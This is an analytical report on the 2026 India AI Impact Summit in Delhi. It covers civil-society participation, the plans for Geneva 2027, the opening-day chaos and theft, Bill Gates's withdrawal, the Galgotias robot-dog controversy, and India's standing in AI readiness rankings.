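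- Help participants with visas and travel.
- Review what became of earlier commitments before announcing new ones.
- Publish summaries that explain how outside contributions affected the final decisions.

The summaries would probably do the most good for the least money. If India had published one, anyone could check GNI's claim about the language commitment. A host that ignored every submission would have to admit it or publish an embarrassingly vague summary.

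All four authors work for GNI or the Delhi law centre, which organise the kind of participation they recommend. They also had almost a year of contact with the government and a place in two expert groups, which put them closer to the preparations than most critics. This gives more weight to their view that wider participation hardly affected decisions.

### AI Now and the language of impact

AI Now had doubted whether civil society should go to Delhi. In a January essay written with Aapti and another research group, The Maybe, it criticised opaque organisation and "often box-checking participatory channels", and suggested that campaigns against particular data centres or national policies might be a better use of time. The reason to engage was that critics could hold the government to the summit's own language, such as the promise to "democratise" AI.

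The essay warned that democratising AI could mean breaking up a few companies' control over chips and data, or just that "everyone gets an LLM" (a large language model). It cited India's open digital payments system as a cautionary example. The system's openness widened access but did not spread power very far. Any company can build on it, but Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate it.

In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, written for AI Now in March, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) concluded that talk of impact had "little effect on outcomes", and that commitments from both governments and industry were vague and mostly about getting more people to use AI. They wrote that the summit's language centred on people's needs, but "without the people themselves". Both had helped write the January forecast, so they were assessing their own prediction. The declaration mostly supports their conclusions, since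 its signatories only took note of the charter on democratising AI.

Alanoca and Okolo extend the argument about language. They think that when civil society is absent, companies get to define words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". At the summit, Sam Altman defended AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which they cite as the kind of comparison that goes unchallenged. The example is imperfect because critics could and did object afterwards, but a rebuttal in an article six weeks later reaches fewer ministers than a challenge at the summit itself.

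Deshmukh and Samdub recommend that campaigners keep using the summit's vocabulary, but ask for evidence behind each promise and tie words to particular cases. Anyone giving a speech on the "future of work", for example, should have to account for the people who label training data. The two also want small community projects to pool their computing power and bargain together. AI Now and Aapti responded more lightly, with a bingo card of summit jargon.

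### The official defence and the Swiss plans

Supporters of the summit answer the criticism partly by pointing to who attended. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) says that the Delhi summit had participation from Global South organisations "in a way that earlier summits had not". Singh and colleagues argue that working groups on skills and inclusion gave those subjects institutional weight they had lacked. Neither point contradicts the critics, who mostly accept that more people took part but object that participants had little say in decisions.

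Kavita Bhatia, the chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, and Anurag Deb, an adviser to MeitY, defended the summit on different grounds. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports their argument that wider access to computing power and data would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers". This is a serious case for the summit's priorities, but it concerns what countries can build. More computing power would not in itself give unions a say in how employers use it.

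Switzerland, the next host, began consulting early. On 1 April, two Swiss ambassadors co-moderated an invitation-only roundtable in Zurich, and an open online call had drawn 55 submissions when the organisers wrote their report, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap*. On 6 May, the Swiss communications office co-hosted an online workshop with GNI and the law centre for more than 65 people. Swiss officials said that hearing from people and companies in the Global South was a particular priority and that they wanted the summit to be as multistakeholder as possible.

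Participants most consistently asked for a dedicated travel fund, because Geneva is expensive. They also wanted help with visa applications, since visas are uncertain, a formal role in setting the agenda, and a public register listing each commitment with a named owner and a deadline. Alanoca and Okolo are also wary of Geneva as a location because it already hosts the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit, where by their account almost half of the previous year's speakers came from technology companies.

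In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance (SWI swissinfo.ch, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). He was speaking at the UN dialogue on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries, and told the UN to set an example in its own practices, La Télé reported. The principle applied to everyone and did not commit Switzerland to any particular change in 2027.

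The firmest Swiss promise so far is a series of events called Road to Geneva. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says these will include consultations in the months before the summit, open to civil society, governments, businesses and researchers. That is the right time for them, because officials settled the Delhi text early. But the August plans describe the consultations as a way to start discussions and do not give civil society a part in drafting the outcome. Human rights have also become less prominent. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) named them as one focus of the summit, but neither of the two priorities the Swiss Federal Council announced in August mentions them.

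## Crowds, traffic and disorder in Delhi

Admitting the public was India's best answer to the complaint that AI summits shut people out. The event's popularity explains some of the week's disorder, such as the queues, and organisers could easily blame it for the rest. But arrangements for important guests caused the traffic and the clearing of the exhibition hall on the first day.

### Monday's closed gates

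Punit Jain, founder of the technology platform Reskilll, summed up Monday 16 February in a post: queues at 7 am, entry at 9 am, a full evacuation at noon and the prime minister's visit at 5 pm. The Week's *Day one of India AI Impact Summit sees thefts, long queues* (2026) included this post and several like it.

Guards evacuated the expo for a security sweep before Modi opened it. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports that exhibitors said guards threw them out without warning, and that the gates then stayed shut until about 6 pm. The Prime Minister's Office had announced the evening visit a day earlier, so the organisers could have given every stallholder a time to leave. The guards also don't seem to have agreed on a plan. Dhananjay Yadav, who runs NeoSapien, a Bengaluru maker of AI wearables, understood that Modi was coming at 2 pm. One group of officers let him stay at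 his stall, then a second ordered him out.

Maitreya Wagh, co-founder of the voice AI company Bolna, couldn't reach his own booth and joked about setting up a smaller one in a café. The Pioneer's *Chaos, swelling crowds, traffic snarls mark opening of India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that speakers waited in the same crowds and that staff seemed to make no clear distinction between people with and without passes. Inside, visitors sat on stairs and floors. The BBC's *Long queues and confusion mar first day of India's landmark AI summit* (Sebastian, 2026) quotes the founder of a healthcare company who enjoyed some "excellent sessions" but said that guards had closed others because of overcrowding.

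Journalists spent much of the day trying to find out whether they needed a QR code or a physical pass, and some passes weren't ready. Some people due to speak on Tuesday still had no confirmed session, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *India's AI Summit opening in New Delhi marred by long queues, confusion* (2026). Visitors also complained that food stalls took only cash, despite India's pride in its digital payment system. Shaastra describes visitors using that system to buy biryani and momos, so the problem either affected only some stalls or did not last.

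The Week repeats remarks from two interviews by the business newspaper Mint. Daniel Otieno, a Kenyan specialist in AI literacy, said that finding the way around was one of the biggest challenges and that security staff were not equipped to understand and guide foreign delegates. Romil Rungta, an exhibitor from the Bengaluru startup YuVerse, said the food counters had also shut, leaving people to wander for hours. He considered the money spent on the first day wasted and compared the experience to being in jail. *Day 1 Of Delhi’s Hyped AI Summit 2026 Was Full Of Issues* (ED Times, 2026) cites Mint on shortages of water, shade and seating.

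NeoSapien's loss became the best-known story of the day. Yadav had asked the guards whether to take the company's devices with him, and they replied that others were leaving even laptops behind. When the gates reopened, the devices were gone. On Tuesday a senior officer said that police had received no complaint, according to The Independent's *India’s flagship AI summit descends into chaos amid long queues*. ThePrint's *Startup CEO alleges wearable device stolen at AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that police opened a case the same day. Yadav later said that police had recovered the devices after checking CCTV footage.

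Some later accounts made the theft sound bigger. *The Delhi That AI Summit's VIPs Won't See*, a column in The Indian Express, describes a booth "wiped clean" of all its owners' belongings, whereas the police complaint concerned a wearable device. Several reports mention "thefts" but name only one victim, NeoSapien.

### From the apology to the extra day

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw apologised on Tuesday. "If anybody has faced any problems yesterday, we apologise for that," he said, adding that a "war room" had been operating since Monday. Voice&Data (2026) calls this the government's first formal response to the criticism. Vaishnaw also described the organisation as "very smooth now". Sebastian quotes him as saying "very slow", almost certainly a mishearing, since he was praising the organisation. Even "smooth" was an overstatement. The Independent reported that queues had eased only slightly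 by Tuesday morning, though Shaastra reported "some semblance of order" by the second day.

On Wednesday, one day after the apology, guards told about 300 exhibitors to leave so that more security checks could take place, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Did India's Tech Push Just Take a Hit?* (2026). The organisers had evidently not solved the problem that caused the most anger on Monday.

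Traffic was disrupted all week. Delhi police close roads to let important people through, which locals call "VIP movements". One convoy causes a short delay, but more than 20 heads of state and government and dozens of chief executives were in Delhi that week. If 20 leaders each made one trip in and one trip out a day, and police held traffic for ten minutes each time, the closures would add up to more than six and a half hours a day. The real total may have been lower, because convoys can share a closure or use different roads, but traffic also stays jammed after each closure ends.

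Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spent 45 minutes at a roadblock on the way to an evening event about the report at the Canadian embassy. He addressed the guests over a blurry video link and changed his route to reach a dinner with Modi. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who heads a company, missed the dinner after four hours in traffic and ordered room service at 11 pm. Nolan also describes a woman who travelled for three hours and then queued for two, and people who walked miles from the venue because they could not find taxis or shuttle buses.

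Mukesh Ambani, the summit's largest investor, had so much trouble getting in through security that his speech started late, according to *Modi’s chaotic AI summit showed India’s clout and constraints* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The News. His company, Reliance, pledged $110 billion.

At a press briefing on Friday, Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success", thanked the police, and accused Congress, the main opposition party, of trying to disrupt it, apparently referring to a shirtless protest in the expo hall. When the last questioner, a student and freelance journalist, asked what the government had learned from running such a large event, Vaishnaw replied, "ok, thank you", and the briefing ended. Digital Watch Observatory's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) has the transcript.

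The extra day, Saturday 21 February, made up for some of the time visitors had lost on Monday and Thursday. It also gave officials more time to collect endorsements for the declaration. Vaishnaw had said on Friday that they wanted to "maximize the numbers".

### Why it went wrong

Officials mainly blamed the turnout, which Outlook India says exceeded expectations. Entry was free, and the visitors ranged from high school students to cabinet ministers, according to New India Abroad's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). One official said about 80,000 people had arrived at once.

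However, the size of the crowd should not have been a surprise. The day before the opening, the Prime Minister's Office forecast 250,000 visitors to the expo, an average of 62,500 on each of the four days it was open to the public (it was closed to them on Thursday). Monday's attendance was probably 70,000, only 12% above that average, so a venue that could not cope with Monday's crowd would also have struggled with the one the organisers had planned for.

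The second cause was security. The same complex held a public fair and a meeting of world leaders, so guards had to search halls that thousands of people were already using. Politico, quoted in The Wire, reported that crossing the venue could involve several security checks and that guards occasionally treated laptops and car keys as hazards. The list of banned items also included earbuds and cosmetics. Guards enforced it unevenly, so visitors could not know what to leave at home, and several journalists had to argue to bring in their laptops.

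The venue's location added to the traffic problems. Mathura Road runs past Bharat Mandapam and is a main route into it. Before the annual trade fair in November, police warned of congestion on Mathura Road and Purana Qila Road and urged visitors to take the metro, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi Traffic Police warns of congestion on Mathura Road, Purana Qila Road* (2026). The summit's organisers could therefore have expected congestion on these roads even without convoys.

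The most serious complaint about the preparations is The Wire's report that homeless people living along Mathura Road were forcibly evicted in the week before the summit. The Wire gives this one sentence, without stating who carried out the evictions, how many people had to leave or where they went, so the evidence is thin for such a serious charge. If the report is accurate, these people lost far more than any delegate stuck in traffic, and Vaishnaw's apology to visitors and exhibitors did not cover them.

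### Amodei's remark and the party dispute

In June, a photograph revived the argument over how the summit was organised. On the Thursday of the summit, Modi had asked 13 technology executives on stage to join hands and raise them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI stood side by side but did not hold each other's hands, and eventually raised their fists. Amodei used to work at OpenAI, and the two companies are now fierce rivals.

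Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about the moment in an interview that went online on 17 June. He called the summit "extremely disorganised". He said the executives came up at the last minute, and somebody changed their order, took a picture and then "ordered us all to, like, hold hands". He added that he was "not saying anything bad about India in particular", because all international summits with heads of state are "super disorganised".

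Chang pointed out that everyone else had managed to hold hands. Amodei also had an obvious reason to prefer a story about poor organisation to one about a feud. Altman had given a similar account in February, saying he "didn't know what was happening" (Fortune, 2026). This supports Amodei's version a little, but Altman had the same reason to play down the rivalry.

Congress politicians circulated the clip. Amitabh Dubey, who runs research and monitoring for the party, posted it on X, and Abhishek Singhvi said the summit had been for "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya, head of information technology for the governing BJP, replied that the "India-loathing Congress ecosystem" was spreading an edited clip to malign a "hugely successful" summit. Sunil (2026) reports both sides in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India’s AI Summit ‘disorganized’*.

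Malviya was right that Amodei had not singled India out. But even with the missing words restored, Amodei was still criticising the summit, since he said that Delhi was extremely disorganised and that other summits are too. Congress treated a remark about a group photograph, which Amodei made to explain an awkward minute on stage, as a judgement on the whole event. The exhibitors who spent Monday afternoon outside the gates are much better sources on how the summit was run.

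The two parties had already argued over the summit in February. Congress president Mallikarjun Kharge accused the government of mismanagement and of embarrassing the country. His party also reposted Rungta's complaint and said that Modi had embarrassed India by "gatecrashing the AI Summit" for a photo opportunity. "Gatecrashing" is inaccurate, since Modi was the host and his visit was on the programme, but it is fair to criticise the visit for closing the exhibition for about six hours.

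### How much the crowd explains

The best defence of the organisers is that they let the public in. Attendees told NBC News that the summit was accessible to far more people than the earlier ones. A small, invitation-only conference would have avoided the hours-long queues, but opening the summit to the public was worth some crowding.

The size of the crowd doesn't explain the traffic during the AI summit, since road closures and cordons can evidently paralyse central Delhi without hundreds of thousands of visitors. ABC News' *New Delhi residents face traffic chaos as India prepares to host BRICS* (2026) describes the disruption before a diplomatic summit that was due to be held at Bharat Mandapam in September. That summit was for the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, and was not a public fair. Hindustan Times' *'1km turns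 into 8km'* (2026) describes parts of the city as tightly controlled security zones.

| Failure | Did the crowd cause it? | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long queues and full rooms | Mostly | Visitors missed sessions |
| Clearing the hall on Monday | No, the cause was Modi's visit | Exhibitors lost most of a day |
| Road closures | No, the cause was official convoys | Speakers and delegates missed events |
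| Late notice of session times | No | Speakers had too little time to plan |
| Weak phone signal and no wi-fi | Partly | Mostly annoyance |
| Theft of the NeoSapien devices | No, they vanished after guards cleared the hall | One startup lost its display until police found it |

The disorder had little effect on the summit's official results. Officials had settled the substance of the declaration before attendees arrived, and Ambani still made his pledge despite starting late. Reema Bhattacharya of the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft told Bloomberg that India wanted to be seen as the leader of the Global South and had "achieved what they wanted to achieve".

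The panels were disrupted more than Bengio's session, where the audience did get to hear him. Several panels appeared to go ahead with at least one speaker missing, and some people who had flown to Delhi to take part in a discussion were stuck in traffic while it took place.

Small exhibitors probably lost the most, because they could not recover customers who had gone home, whereas Ambani could give his speech late and still make headlines. Yadav said that NeoSapien had paid for flights, accommodation, logistics and its booth. Stallholders had about three hours of visitors on Monday before the evacuation, and the expo was then closed to the public for all of Thursday. It was meant to show hundreds of startups to customers and investors, which it could not do while closed.

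## Bill Gates's withdrawal and the Chinese robot dog

Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, lost its place in the expo on Wednesday 18 February after a staff member told state television that the university had developed a robot dog that a Chinese company sells to the public. The next day, Bill Gates pulled out of a keynote speech hours before he was due to give it. Critics cited both episodes, along with the queues and traffic, as signs of weak preparation. The organisers deserve some of the blame for each, but a few critics drew much larger conclusions than the facts support.

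### How Gates came to withdraw

The organisers had scheduled Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, to speak at 11:50 on Thursday 19 February, according to Rediff's *Is Bill Gates attending AI Impact Summit at New Delhi?* (2026). In January, the US Department of Justice had released emails showing contact between the foundation's staff and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The emails suggested that Gates and Epstein met several times to discuss Gates's philanthropy after Epstein's release from an earlier prison term. *As Gates' Epstein connection unnerves staff, his foundation looks for a way* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told staff on 5 February that he felt "somewhat sullied" by any association with Epstein.

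Gates landed in India on Monday 16 February and met the chief minister of the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The opposition Congress party attacked the state government for hosting him. Anup Dhote, a Congress politician, said that after the release of the files "anyone should avoid meeting him", as The Statesman (2026) reports.

On Tuesday, Gates's name was missing from the list of speakers on the summit website. Government sources told the news agency PTI that he would not attend, and linked this to the files (*Bill Gates not to attend AI Impact Summit, say govt sources*, 2026). The foundation contradicted them the same day, saying that Gates would deliver the keynote "as scheduled". In the statement, which The Wire reproduces, the foundation also praised India's progress on AI under Modi's leadership.

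On Thursday morning the foundation announced that Gates would not speak after all. It said it had made the decision after careful consideration, "to ensure the focus remains on the AI Summit's key priorities", and gave no other reason. Ankur Vora, president of its Africa and India offices, was to speak instead, according to Agence France-Presse's *Bill Gates backs out of India AI Impact Summit speech*.

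The Epstein files almost certainly explain Gates's withdrawal, since nothing else about him was likely to distract from the summit that week. But the only people in the government who linked the two did so anonymously, and the foundation never linked them. It is also unclear who made the decision. Officials may have dropped Gates on Tuesday and spent two days persuading the foundation to agree, or Gates may have changed his mind.

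The organisers had at least two weeks between the release of the emails and Gates's arrival to decide whether they still wanted him to speak. They could have stood by the invitation or quietly withdrawn it. Instead, officials briefed reporters against him when he was already in India. The foundation shares the blame because it publicly confirmed his speech, then cancelled it two days later.

Gates denies any wrongdoing, and none of Epstein's victims has accused him of any. His spokesperson said that claims about his private life in emails that appeared to come from Epstein were "absolutely absurd and completely false". In June, Gates told a US House committee that meeting Epstein had been a "grave error in judgment", but that he never saw any sign of continuing crimes, according to Fortune (2026). According to Pollard (2026), a review that the Gates Foundation commissioned from the law firm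 WilmerHale found that Gates and foundation staff met Epstein about 30 times between 2011 and 2014, although employees had warned of the risk to the foundation's reputation. The lawyers found no evidence that the foundation paid Epstein or broke the law.

### Jensen Huang's cancellation

Another keynote speaker had already withdrawn. On 14 February, two days before the summit opened, Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not travel to India "due to unforeseen circumstances", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels Visit to India AI Impact Summit* reports. Nvidia sent a delegation led by Jay Puri, an executive vice president. Vishal Dhupar, its managing director for South Asia, later said that Huang had been ill.

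PTI reported that "some had linked" Huang's absence to Gates's presence, but did not say who had done so or why. Nvidia's first explanation was vague enough to encourage such guesses, but there is no evidence for the link, and illness is an ordinary reason to cancel a long flight.

Reuters' *Bill Gates pulls out of India AI summit* (2026) describes Gates's absence as "followed by" Huang's cancellation, but Huang had cancelled five days earlier. The error matters a little because it makes the speakers seem to be leaving as the disorder got worse. Huang cancelled before the expo opened, so he can't have been reacting to the queues or the traffic.

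### What the university said about its robot

The robot dog at the Galgotias stall walked, gestured and interacted with visitors, and became one of the most popular exhibits at the expo. The university called it Orion, short for "Operational Robotic Intelligence Node". Neha Singh, who teaches communications there, told the state broadcaster DD News that it had been "developed by the Centre of Excellence at Galgotias University". Scroll, an Indian news site, dates her statement to Monday, while other reports suggest Tuesday.

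People on social media soon recognised the robot as the Go2, made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics and widely used in research and teaching. Roy (2026), in *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display*, gives its starting price as $1,600. The Express Tribune's *Indian university leaves AI summit after presenting Chinese robot as its own* (2026) gives a price of about $2,800, possibly for a better-equipped version.

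The university's first response, on Tuesday evening, made things worse. It said it had bought the robot from Unitree for its students to experiment with, which was true, and that it had never claimed to have built it. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, called the second part "a plain falsehood", because Singh's interview was still available online. The university also complained of a "propaganda campaign". On Wednesday, Singh said perhaps she had not communicated clearly.

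The organisers told the university to leave that day, and someone cut the power to its stall. MeitY's S. Krishnan avoided judging the claim, telling reporters that "we just don't want the controversy". At 5:04 pm the university's registrar apologised for the "confusion", blaming one "ill-informed" representative who did not know where the robot came from and was not authorised to speak to the press. The registrar denied any "institutional intent to misrepresent". In a written reply to Parliament on 27 March, quoted in PTI's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo* (2026), the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada said that the university had made "a misleading statement".

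It is hard to put all the blame on Singh, because the university had also promoted the robot in a press release. The release, NewsVoir's *Galgotias University Pavilion Emerges as a Key Attraction at AI Impact Summit* (2026), called Orion "a major crowd puller" in a showcase of the university's AI investments, worth over 3.5 billion rupees (nearly $40 million), and did not mention Unitree. At the price Scroll reported, about 140,000 rupees, the robot made up about 0.004% of that sum.

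Alt News questioned a second exhibit. In the same interview, Singh presented "India's first drone soccer arena" and said the university had done all the engineering. Alt News found that the drone closely resembled a semi-assembled model sold by Helsel Group, a South Korean company. A close resemblance in photographs is weaker evidence than the identification of the Go2, and the university may have built the rest of the arena. But the resemblance suggests that Singh's mistake about the robot was part of a habit of overstating the university's role.

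A planned deception still seems unlikely. Another staff member said that the university "never tried to hide the logo" on the robot, and anyone trying to pass it off as their own design would presumably have hidden it. More likely, the university gave a bought machine an impressive name, advertised it without saying who made it, and put someone on camera who either didn't know the university hadn't built it or didn't make that clear.

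### What the organisers failed to check

Nobody had formally checked what exhibitors planned to show. An unnamed official said the organisers had assumed participants would police themselves, according to Vibes of India's *First-Come, First-Served, No Questions Asked* (2026). Krishnan also said the expo ran on good faith.

The size of the university's stall added to the suspicion. It covered 155 square metres, while four of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's leading public engineering schools, and a related research foundation had 130 between them. John Brittas, a communist member of parliament, accused the university of having the patronage of politicians from Modi's party, the BJP. But the evidence on the stall doesn't point to favouritism. The Tribune's *Bigger than IITs’, Galgotias’ stall raises eyebrows days after exit* (2026) reports that a government technology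 agency let the space to whoever booked first, at a uniform 9,000 rupees per square metre. The university paid about 1.4 million rupees, with no sign of a discount. The organisers didn't consider the merit of the exhibits when allocating space.

A technical inspection of every stall would have been a large job, since there were more than 900 exhibitors. Asking exhibitors on a form who had made each main exhibit would have taken very little work, and might have made the university think about its answer.

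The ministry promoted the exhibit without checking it. MeitY's official account shared a clip of the DD News report, and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw posted footage of the robot while praising "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is another name for India). Both later deleted their posts. These posts are much better evidence of poor preparation than the university's claim, because the ministry running the summit helped spread a false claim about Indian technology that members of the public could disprove within hours.

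### Did the absences matter?

Critics disagreed about how much Gates's absence mattered. Down To Earth said it "did not matter" and directed its anger at the data centre plan instead. The headline of Fortune's *Bill Gates pulls out of India's AI summit at the last minute* (Nolan, 2026) called it "the latest blow to an event dogged by organizational chaos", but the article called it only "the latest hiccup". Reuters also wrote of "another blow".

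Down To Earth is right about the outcomes. Gates's speech could not have changed the declaration, and his foundation still announced its language partnership in September. Nvidia's Indian partners went ahead with their announcements without Huang. But the summit was also meant to promote India, and losing two famous speakers hurt that effort. In a later article, Nolan credited the summit with a declaration, company commitments and investment pledges, but wrote that its execution "at points descended into farce". A similarly mixed judgment of the withdrawals seems fair, since they brought bad publicity but changed little of substance.

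Delegates also told Nolan that the main hall was less than half full for Thursday's keynotes. The organisers had shut the public out that day, so the empty seats are poor evidence that people had lost interest in the speakers.

### What one robot can show about India

Politicians and commentators used the robot to make broader arguments. Congress said the government had made India a "laughing stock" because "Chinese robots are being displayed as our own", although the known case involved one robot. Rahul Gandhi, its leader in the lower house, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle". The economist Kaushik Basu blamed people who would rather show that their ancestors did science 5,000 years ago than study it themselves. Nothing in the episode supports Basu's explanation, since a university can exaggerate its work without any interest in ancient history.

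The Tribune's commentary *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits* calls the robot dog episode minor but treats it as a sign that India's talk of AI sovereignty rests on a "global stack it does not control". This stack consists of computing power, the models trained with it, and the applications people use. The commentary considers India strong in applications, citing its digital identity and payments systems, and credits Indian firms with launching language models. Its main concern is computing power, where foreign suppliers and governments have leverage over chips, cloud services and prices.

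The concern about India's dependence on foreign technology is justified, but the robot is not evidence for it. Galgotias would lose a teaching aid if Unitree stopped selling to India, whereas India would struggle to fill its planned data centres if the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. India would have been just as dependent if the university had honestly labelled the robot as a Chinese product. The robot became newsworthy because of the false claim, which is evidence about the university's honesty and the ministry's checks.

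One stall is also a tiny sample. Tapas Bhattachary, the DD News reporter who interviewed Singh, said that one exhibitor among hundreds failing to be upfront would not make him give up on India's innovative young people. There were more than 900 exhibitors, so one is about 0.1%. But nobody checked the others systematically, so the true share that misled visitors could be higher.

Other exhibits at the same expo are better evidence than the robot dog of what India can build. Shaastra lists two language models from the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a 17-billion-parameter model from the BharatGen project that works in 22 Indian languages. These show that Indian teams can train fairly large models, but not that India is independent in computing power. Associated Press' *Bill Gates’ foundation says sudden withdrawal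 was ‘to ensure the focus remains’* (2026) reports that India lags in developing large models like those of OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because of limited access to advanced chips.

Some honest exhibitors faced suspicion for the rest of the week. At the Bihar state stall, the startup NeoGenTech was showing a humanoid robot that could gesture and speak several languages, though its legs were unfinished. Its staff repeatedly had to assure visitors that they were "not pulling a Galgotias".

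## India's place in AI readiness rankings

India ranked 27th of 195 governments in the Government AI Readiness Index, from the London consultancy Oxford Insights, and third in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Mathias and Bhagowati (2026) compared both rankings with the summit in *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness*, published in the Hindustan Times on 1 May. They thought the summit showed that India wants to shape AI as well as take part in it, and called the rankings a "sobering reality check". In their view, India's AI market is "sprinting ahead" while its institutions are still catching up.

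Indian leaders had invited such comparisons. At the summit, Modi said India should be among the top three AI superpowers, "not just in consumption, but in creation", as quoted in The Week's *India needs more than a summit to open the doors to AI glory* (2026). According to The Wire's *India's AI vibrancy is real*, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had cited the Stanford ranking at Davos a few weeks earlier when disagreeing with the head of the International Monetary Fund, who had placed India in the second tier of AI powers.

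### When the rankings came out

The Stanford and Oxford rankings were both about two months old when the summit opened on 16 February. Mathias and Bhagowati write that they came out "within weeks of the summit", which readers could easily take to mean just after it. Business Today's *Global AI race* (2025) reported the Stanford ranking on 14 December. The Saudi state news agency reported the Oxford index on 21 December, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025). Two days later, *+14 spots in a year* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, celebrated that country's 40th place.

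Oxford Insights then had to replace its index because the December edition contained wrong scores and ranks. The corrected edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), came out in January, before the summit, and ranks India 27th. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) had reported the Philippines in 49th place, China in sixth and Taiwan in 26th. In the corrected table they are 43rd, eighth and 31st. Differences of two or three places mean very little if fixing errors can move a country by six, as it did the Philippines.

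The Stanford figures are for 2024, so they were more than a year old by the time of the summit, and neither ranking could have measured what happened there.

### What Oxford Insights measured

Iida and colleagues assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They group 69 indicators for each country into 14 dimensions and combine these into six pillars. India scores 66.55 out of 100 overall. The table shows its score on each pillar and its rank among the 195 countries.

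| Pillar | What it covers | India's score | India's rank | Apparent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A national AI plan, money for it and international cooperation | 96.00 | Joint 5th | 10% |
| Public sector adoption | The government's own use of AI and its online services | 79.07 | 31st | 15% |
| Governance | Principles and rules that protect people's rights, and how the state applies them | 64.03 | 76th | 15% |
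| AI infrastructure | Computing power, supporting technology and data | 63.31 | 21st | 25% |
| Resilience | Managing AI's social, economic, environmental and security risks | 59.46 | 40th | 10% |
| Development and diffusion | The AI industry, skilled workers and the spread of AI through the economy | 54.85 | 25th | 25% |

The weights in the last column are inferred from the scores. They reproduce the published totals for India, the United States, France and Britain to within about a hundredth of a point. The choice of weights hardly affects India's position, which would be 26th if all six pillars counted equally.

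India's position varies much more between pillars. On policy capacity, it ties with Estonia, Poland and South Korea, behind only Australia, Britain, Egypt and Serbia. On governance, it ranks below Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana and Jamaica.

The index doesn't seem to penalise India simply for choosing light regulation. Iida and colleagues accept that some governments will use "soft law", meaning guidance and voluntary programmes, to reach the same goals as legislation. Japan relies mostly on guidance and scored 80.46 on governance, 16 points more than India. The United States, whose delegation in Delhi rejected global governance of AI, scored 82.50.

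Mathias and Bhagowati describe India's performance as middling on governance, regulatory quality and public-sector capability. They are right about governance, but India's government ranks well above the middle of the 195 governments on policy capacity (joint fifth) and adoption (31st). The Oxford scores also don't clearly show that India's market is more advanced than its institutions. India's lowest pillar score is for development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry. Most countries score poorly on that pillar, so India's rank of 25th is a better guide than its raw score, but it is still far below third.

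India leads South and Central Asia comfortably. Turkey is second in the region, ranking 53rd overall with a score of 58.91, and Kazakhstan is third, ranking 58th with 56.70. The regional average is 42.08. India compares less well within the wider Global South, which it wanted to represent at the summit, since China came eighth and Brazil 22nd.

### Did India really climb 19 places?

India ranked 46th of 188 countries in the 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' AI readiness ranking, according to Deccan Herald's *In the global AI race, can India run fast enough*. It rose to 27th the next year, but Oxford Insights had changed its method, so the rise may partly reflect that change.

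The 2024 index measured how ready governments were to use AI in delivering public services. UCLA's *Data Critique* explains that it had 40 indicators in three pillars, which covered government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Each pillar counted for a third of the score. The 2025 index measures readiness more broadly, with more indicators and different pillars. A country's rank could therefore have changed even if its government had done nothing that year.

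Other countries also made unusually large jumps in the 2025 edition, with Spain rising from 31st to 13th and China from 23rd to 8th. The new method probably explains much of this movement.

Iida and colleagues nonetheless credit India with "strong year-on-year progress". They cite its new AI governance guidelines, its planned AI Governance Group and supporting expert committee, and almost $1.3 billion for AI infrastructure over five years. India did take these steps, and some of them may have raised its score. But the 19-place change is not a measure of progress without scoring India's 2024 record by the 2025 method.

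### How India came third at Stanford

Stanford's tool is an online dashboard that measures how active a country's AI sector is. It combines 42 indicators in eight areas, including research, the economy, infrastructure, government policy and public opinion, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. It covers far fewer countries than the Oxford index. *India vaults to global AI top three, overtakes UK & South Korea* (2025), an article in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, gives the number as 36.

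India scored 21.59, compared with 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for Britain. It was about 15 points behind second place but only five ahead of fifth. Its score was little more than a quarter of the American score, compared with three-quarters in the Oxford index, where it came 27th, though the two scales are not directly comparable. India came third despite being far behind the two leaders because the other countries also had low scores.

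India owes its place largely to its workforce. The Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* reported the week before the summit that India ranked first for the spread of AI skills and for AI hiring. It ranked second for AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and for how favourably people discuss AI on social media. Social media opinion is an odd measure of national strength, since the public can be enthusiastic about AI even where the industry is small.

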